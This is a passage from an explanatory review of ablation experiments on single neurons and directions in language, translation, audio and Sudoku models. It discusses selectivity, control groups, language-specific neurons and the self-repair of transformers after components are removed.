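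They first tested the linguistic ranking on the classifier itself. They kept only the top or bottom tenth of the units, and either set the rest to zero in the existing classifier or trained a new one on that tenth. These are the results for English parts of speech in the translation network, where a classifier with all the units was right 93.5 percent of the time.

| Units kept | Original classifier | Refitted classifier |
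|---|---|---|
| top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |

Refitting the classifier raised accuracy with the bottom tenth of units by 65 points. Those units look almost useless with the original classifier, but the refitted one recovers most of the full layer's accuracy. Some of that accuracy may come from recognizing particular words, since always choosing a word's most common part of speech is right 91.6 percent of the time.

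Dalvi and colleagues then set units in the translation network to zero, without retraining it, and measured the translations with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for their overlap with human translations. Removing the top 50 units in the cross-model ranking, 2.5 percent of the total, lowered the score by 15 to 20 points. Removing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 0.5. Removing units in the order of the linguistic ranking lowered the score less than removing them from the top of the cross-model ranking, but more than removing them from the bottom.

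Leavitt and Morcos describe this as evidence that removing linguistically selective units does more harm than removing less selective ones, and write that it seems "challenging to reconcile" with the sentiment neuron result. But in the translation network, the units whose removal did less harm were those that least resembled units in other networks, and they may still be selective for linguistic properties. Dalvi and colleagues also don't report removing random units, so it is unclear how much of the damage is due to selectivity.

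The difference in design explains this conflict better than Leavitt and Morcos's suggestion that such conflicts may come from relying on the removal of single units. Neither study switched off units one at a time in a running network. Dalvi and colleagues removed dozens of units together from a network whose later layers had learned to use them, and gave those layers no chance to adjust. Donnelly and Roegiest dropped one column from a table of recorded values and trained a new classifier on the others.

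How much a refitted classifier recovers may also depend on the kind of information removed. Dalvi and colleagues found that information about month names was mainly in a couple of units, while information about nouns and verbs was spread over several dozen. A classifier refitted without the month units might therefore recover much less than Donnelly and Roegiest's did without the sentiment unit.

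### Removing sentiment from newer models

All of these networks are recurrent, and transformers have since largely replaced recurrent networks in language modeling. Nobody appears to have published the missing generation experiment on the 2017 network, but several studies have tested whether transformers depend on their internal representation of sentiment. Most of these studies remove a direction (a weighted mixture of units) instead of a single unit.

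*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) took the predicted labels from the model's own answers, so there was no added classifier to refit. Removing one sentiment direction eliminated 76 percent of the model's above-chance accuracy on SST, which would reduce an accuracy of 90 percent to about 60 percent.

Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, used short stories about nine emotional categories to find a direction, then removed it at every layer while the model ran. Accuracy on sentences from film reviews fell by 5.5 points in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and by 37.2 points, to chance, in a Qwen model of the same size. Removing random directions lowered accuracy by less than a point on average, though Radwan tried only three per model. Adding the direction during generation steered Llama models but not Qwen models. The Qwen models therefore show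 the reverse of the sentiment neuron result, since they need the direction to classify but adding it does not steer what they write.

The damage was much smaller in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026), which removed a set of emotion directions from one layer of two small Qwen models. The control removed random directions that changed the layer's activity by the same amount. On 600 tweets, removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy by 2.39 and 1.10 points more than the control did, or about 14 and 7 tweets. Yet new classifiers trained only on the emotion directions labeled about 90 percent of tweets correctly. As with the sentiment neuron, information that is easy to read from a network can be largely unnecessary to it. Radwan's removal at every layer may have done more damage partly because later layers had no chance to restore the signal.

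Two studies come closer to the 2017 experiment because they change single neurons. In one, *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) raised the activity of one neuron in a small Qwen model, which made a chatbot character's replies more distant. Raters judged this effect stronger than that of altering random neurons, a control that Radford and colleagues did not report. Chawla and Dhiman also warn that replications have found many published single-neuron effects to be fragile or nonspecific.

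*Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) reports that setting the two to four top-ranked neurons in each layer to zero sharply lowered a score for the intended emotion, and that removing up to 128 per layer lowered it only a little more. But the score is computed from the model's internal activity, so it doesn't show whether a reader would find the text less emotional.

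## Single neurons in transformers

Most of the recent sentiment studies removed directions, but other studies have removed individual neurons from transformers. One of the single-neuron studies used a stricter control than any of the experiments on image classifiers.

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words but can also be patches of an image or moves in a game. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that list:

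$$z^{l} = z^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

Here $z^l$ is the running sum after layer $l$. $a^l$ is the output of the layer's attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and $m^l$ is the output of its feedforward part, which processes each token separately. "Neuron" usually means a unit in the feedforward part. After the last layer, the network rescales the sum and turns it into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities.

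Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for neurons that signal particular properties of a text in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Many neurons in the early layers respond to many unrelated phrases, which lets a network represent more features than it has neurons. Removing one of these neurons would probably make the model's predictions slightly worse on many unrelated texts. The middle layers contain neurons that seem dedicated to one kind of text, such as French or Python code. These are the closest equivalents of the bed unit.

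### One neuron for one cell of a Sudoku

The clearest effect of a single neuron appears in a transformer that solves Sudoku puzzles. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an 8-layer network on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million puzzles. Each token places one digit in one cell, and the network predicts the next placement. It solved 97.5 percent of 150,000 new puzzles.

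A Sudoku cell is forced when only one digit remains possible for it. For every neuron in the last feedforward layer and every cell, Kniazev and Fijalkow averaged the neuron's activation separately for each number of digits still possible in the cell. They then compared the average when the cell was forced with the highest of the other averages, and found a large gap for 91 neurons. Of the 81 cells, 71 have one such neuron and 10 have two.

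Each of these neurons raises the logits of all nine digits in its cell by about the same amount, which makes the network fill that cell next. The neurons do not determine the digit. Before the last feedforward layer, the correct digit already ranks first among the nine digits for a forced cell in 98.77 percent of cases.

To test this, the researchers took 1,000 new boards with two forced cells each. On each board, they set the neuron for the cell the network was about to fill, or both neurons if the cell had two, to the average activation. The correct digit's logit fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59. The logit for the other forced cell rose by 0.66.

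The usual measures could miss this damage because filling the second forced cell instead is equally correct. Counting legal moves might suggest that the neuron hardly matters, even though removing it changes which move the network makes.

### Comparing two effects on the same board

A class can lose more accuracy than others after an ablation simply because the network's predictions for it change easily. Suppose removing a unit reduces the correct label's lead over its nearest rival by 1 on every image. If that lead was 0.5 on youth hostel images and 3 on waterfall images, the network mislabels every youth hostel and no waterfall, even though the unit has no special connection to youth hostels.

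Kniazev and Fijalkow avoided this problem by measuring both cells on the same board in the same run of the network, so the clues and the changed neuron were the same for both. A general disturbance would therefore have lowered both logits. Bau and colleagues had a similar control in their tree experiment, because they could check that the buildings in the same pictures had not changed.

The probabilities are weaker evidence than the logits here because, unlike logits, they have to add up to 1. Lowering the probability in one cell raises it in the other, even if the neuron has nothing to do with the other cell.

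The control also leaves one difference between the cells, since the researchers always removed the neuron for the cell the network preferred. Removing the other cell's neuron on the same boards would show whether the effect is equally specific for that cell.

### Neurons for music genres and vocal emotions

*What Do Neurons Listen To?*, the audio study mentioned earlier, compared classes across different recordings. Its transformer has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each and learned from sound without labels. The researchers calculated how often each neuron was active on each class's recordings and selected those whose activity was concentrated in a few classes. Classical music and jazz shared 26 of these neurons, and angry and happy speech shared 22. Each group makes up less than 0.1 percent of the network's neurons.

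The researchers set each group to zero and measured how well a simple classifier could still label the recordings. They also removed the same number of random neurons.

In the music test, the intact network labeled all the classical and jazz recordings correctly. Removing random neurons had no effect, and the change the researchers report after removing the 26 neurons is an improvement on country and pop. They suggest that the network had mislabeled some recordings because it relied too heavily on these neurons. This resembles the interference that Kanda and colleagues found in image classifiers.

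In the speech test, removing the 22 neurons lowered accuracy on anger and happiness and changed the other emotions only slightly. Removing random neurons caused smaller changes scattered across the emotions.

The speech result is better evidence than the music result that selective neurons matter to their own classes. The music collection has only 100 recordings per genre, so one recording changes a genre's accuracy by at least one point, and small gains on country or pop could be noise.

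### A neuron for German

A language model's average loss over all text can hide damage to one language, just as a classifier's overall accuracy can hide damage to one class. Suppose German makes up 1 percent of the text, and removing a neuron raises the loss on German by 10 percent, from 2.5 to 2.75, without affecting other languages. The average loss then rises by only 0.0025, or about 0.1 percent.

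In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) studied a neuron in layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The neuron is active on German text and distinguishes it almost perfectly from English. Removing the neuron from the fully trained model raised the loss on German text by more than 10 percent.

This neuron was an exception. Quirke and colleagues found 229 neurons that distinguished German from English well at some point in training. For most of them, removing that neuron alone had no noticeable effect on the loss in either language. Many of the 229 detected German only briefly, early in training. Researchers who averaged over all of them would conclude that neurons selective for German are unimportant.

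The layer 3 neuron also became important long after it became selective. By the 13th saved copy of the model, it detected German well. Removing it raised the loss on German by only 0.4 percent at the 20th copy, but by over 10 percent at the 100th. Its selectivity improved a little in that time, so measuring selectivity would have revealed almost nothing of the roughly 25-fold increase in its importance.

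Later layers had learned to use the German neuron. Quirke and colleagues separated its direct effect, which reaches the logits through the running sum, from its indirect effect, which passes through later layers. They measured the direct effect by removing the neuron while holding every later layer at the values it had when the neuron was working. The neuron directly raises the logits of common German tokens. Neurons in later layers also complete common German phrases, but only when the German neuron is active. On phrases chosen because they depended on the neuron, removing it more than doubled the loss.

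The size of these effects depends partly on the replacement value. The researchers set the neuron to its average on English text, which could signal that the text is English. The effects may therefore come from giving later layers false information as well as from removing the neuron's information.

### Choosing language neurons by activity or by effect

Newer studies look for sets of language-specific neurons in much larger models. A common method, which the audio study adapted, selects neurons that are active mainly on text in one language. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) compared it with a method that estimates each neuron's contribution to the output. The second method divides the output score among the neurons, working backward through the layers, and selects neurons whose contributions in one language are concentrated in relatively few texts.

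They set equal numbers of neurons to zero in LLaMA2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and gave it multiple-choice tests in three languages. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Neurons removed | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Vietnamese, chosen by activity | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 |
| Vietnamese, chosen by contribution | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
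| random, same number as for Vietnamese | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 |
| Chinese, chosen by contribution | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| random, same number as for Chinese | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 |

Removing the neurons most active on Vietnamese did not lower the Vietnamese score, while removing those that contributed most lowered it by 15 points. As in the radar study, selecting neurons by estimated effect found important ones that selecting by activity missed.

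The damage was less specific than the 15 points suggest. The questions have four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25 percent. Removing the Vietnamese neurons eliminated all of the model's advantage over guessing in Vietnamese, about two thirds of it in Chinese, and half of it in English. Removing random neurons lowered the Chinese score more than removing the neurons the method chose for Chinese.

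Neurons chosen by activity can still matter on other measures. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) selected neurons for 11 programming languages and English by activity and measured how well the model predicted text without them. In one setting, removing a language's neurons made predictions noticeably worse in that language but hardly affected the others. In other settings, the method found no such neurons for some languages, perhaps because those languages share most of their neurons. A multiple-choice test only requires choosing an answer, so a model could lose some ability to predict Vietnamese words without scoring lower.

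Removing many neurons can also damage a model's general abilities. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025), deactivating one set of 1,000 neurons made LLaMA3-8B produce gibberish in every language tested, while Mistral-7B only became less fluent. If only one language had been tested, the gibberish could have been mistaken for the loss of that language. Deactivating a different set caused some answers to come out in another language, though they still fit the question.

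### Neurons that recur across training runs

Properties other than selectivity might predict a neuron's importance. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, tested whether neurons matter more if they appear in separately trained copies of the same model. They compared five such copies of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 36,864 neurons.

For each neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in another copy whose activity matched it most closely over 5 million tokens. They called a neuron universal if this match was much closer than the best match in a randomly rotated version of the same layer. The rotation mixes the neurons together, so the baseline shows how close a match can be by chance. Between 5 and 6 percent of neurons were universal at the latest stage of training they examined.

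Setting the universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions substantially and raised the loss far more than doing the same to the other neurons. The effect was largest in the first layer, which fits the earlier finding that early layers matter most in image classifiers. The results were similar with looser and stricter definitions of a universal neuron.

The comparison is surprising because the researchers report removing all the non-universal neurons with minimal effect, which would mean that GPT-2 hardly needs about 94 percent of its neurons. The result would be less extreme if they instead removed a smaller control group. They also replaced the neurons' outputs with zero, which can disrupt a transformer's running sum, and the universal neurons may simply have had larger outputs. A control group matched for number, layer and typical activity would separate these explanations.

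The result agrees with Dalvi and colleagues' finding that removing units with close matches in other networks damaged translation most. A neuron can recur in every training run without being tied to one language or topic, so neither experiment shows that selective neurons are important.

### Later layers that make up for a removal

Ablation measures how much the output changes after the rest of the network has responded to the removal. In a transformer, this response can hide much of what the removed part did. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) named this effect after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

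One study used a language model with 7 billion parameters and 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, the researchers replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, so that it no longer carried the relevant information. They then measured how much every later layer added to the logit of the model's original answer.

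A later attention layer often added more to the answer's logit than before, and some late feedforward layers, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, lowered it less. Together, these changes restored about 70 percent of the lost logit in the middle layers, where this response was strongest.

In a hypothetical example, component A adds 2 to the correct answer's logit. In later layers, component B adds 0.5 and component C subtracts 0.8.

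| Contribution to the logit | Intact network | A removed, later layers held fixed | A removed, later layers free to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| C | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| everything else | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| total | 6.0 | 4.0 | 5.4 |

A's direct effect is 2.0, but an ordinary ablation finds a loss of only 0.6. The other 1.4, or 70 percent, is self-repair.

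With redundancy, as in the earlier example of four bed units, removing one unit doesn't change the outputs of the others. In self-repair, B and C change their outputs because A is missing. Researchers can distinguish the two by holding the later layers fixed, which makes no difference to the bed units but raises the measured loss from 0.6 to 2.0 in the table.

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so a network can develop it without having parts removed during training. They conjecture that ordinary training may occasionally break components and so favor networks that still work when this happens.

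Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several families of models when they removed single attention heads, and on ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They define it as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE$$

If removing a head takes away a direct effect of 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found that repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so the model did better without the head.

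Some of the repair comes from the rescaling at the end of the network, which divides the running sum by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the sum smaller, so the remaining contributions are divided by a smaller number and their logits rise. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this restores around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, though they call the figure a rough guide. Setting a head to zero can have an especially large effect on the sum's size, and in one small model it sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had supported that token.

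Single neurons also contribute to the repair. In Llama-7B, the neuron that contributed most to repairing one head restored at least 10 percent of the head's direct effect in over 40 percent of the cases examined. Like component C, many of these neurons normally lower the correct token's logit and do so less once the head is removed. In a smaller model, the neurons responsible varied widely between prompts, so a neuron that looks unimportant on most text may matter when another part fails.

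Self-repair can also reverse a ranking of components by importance. Suppose component A has a direct effect of 2.0 and component B has one of 1.0. If later layers compensate for more than half of the loss of A but none of the loss of B, ablation makes B look more important. Ablation still correctly measures how well the network performs without each component, but it understates A's contribution to the intact network.

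McGrath and colleagues warn that self-repair complicates earlier ablation studies, including the 2018 work by Morcos and colleagues. But McGrath's group removed whole layers of language models, and Rushing and Nanda removed attention heads, so neither study shows how much self-repair follows the loss of one selective unit in an image classifier. Like a transformer, ResNet-50 adds the output of its blocks to a running sum, so researchers could test for self-repair there by removing selective units while holding later blocks fixed.

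Self-repair should matter less for neurons near the output, because fewer layers can compensate for their loss. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) found that language-specific neurons cluster in the deeper layers of several models, and in *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) they were mainly in the final layers of models trained to follow instructions. The Sudoku neurons are in the last feedforward layer, so only the final rescaling can compensate for their removal. That rescaling may also explain why the second forced cell's logit rose by 0.66. If its logit was about 17, the average for the network's top choice in another of Kniazev and Fijalkow's experiments, the rescaling would only have to increase it by 4 percent.
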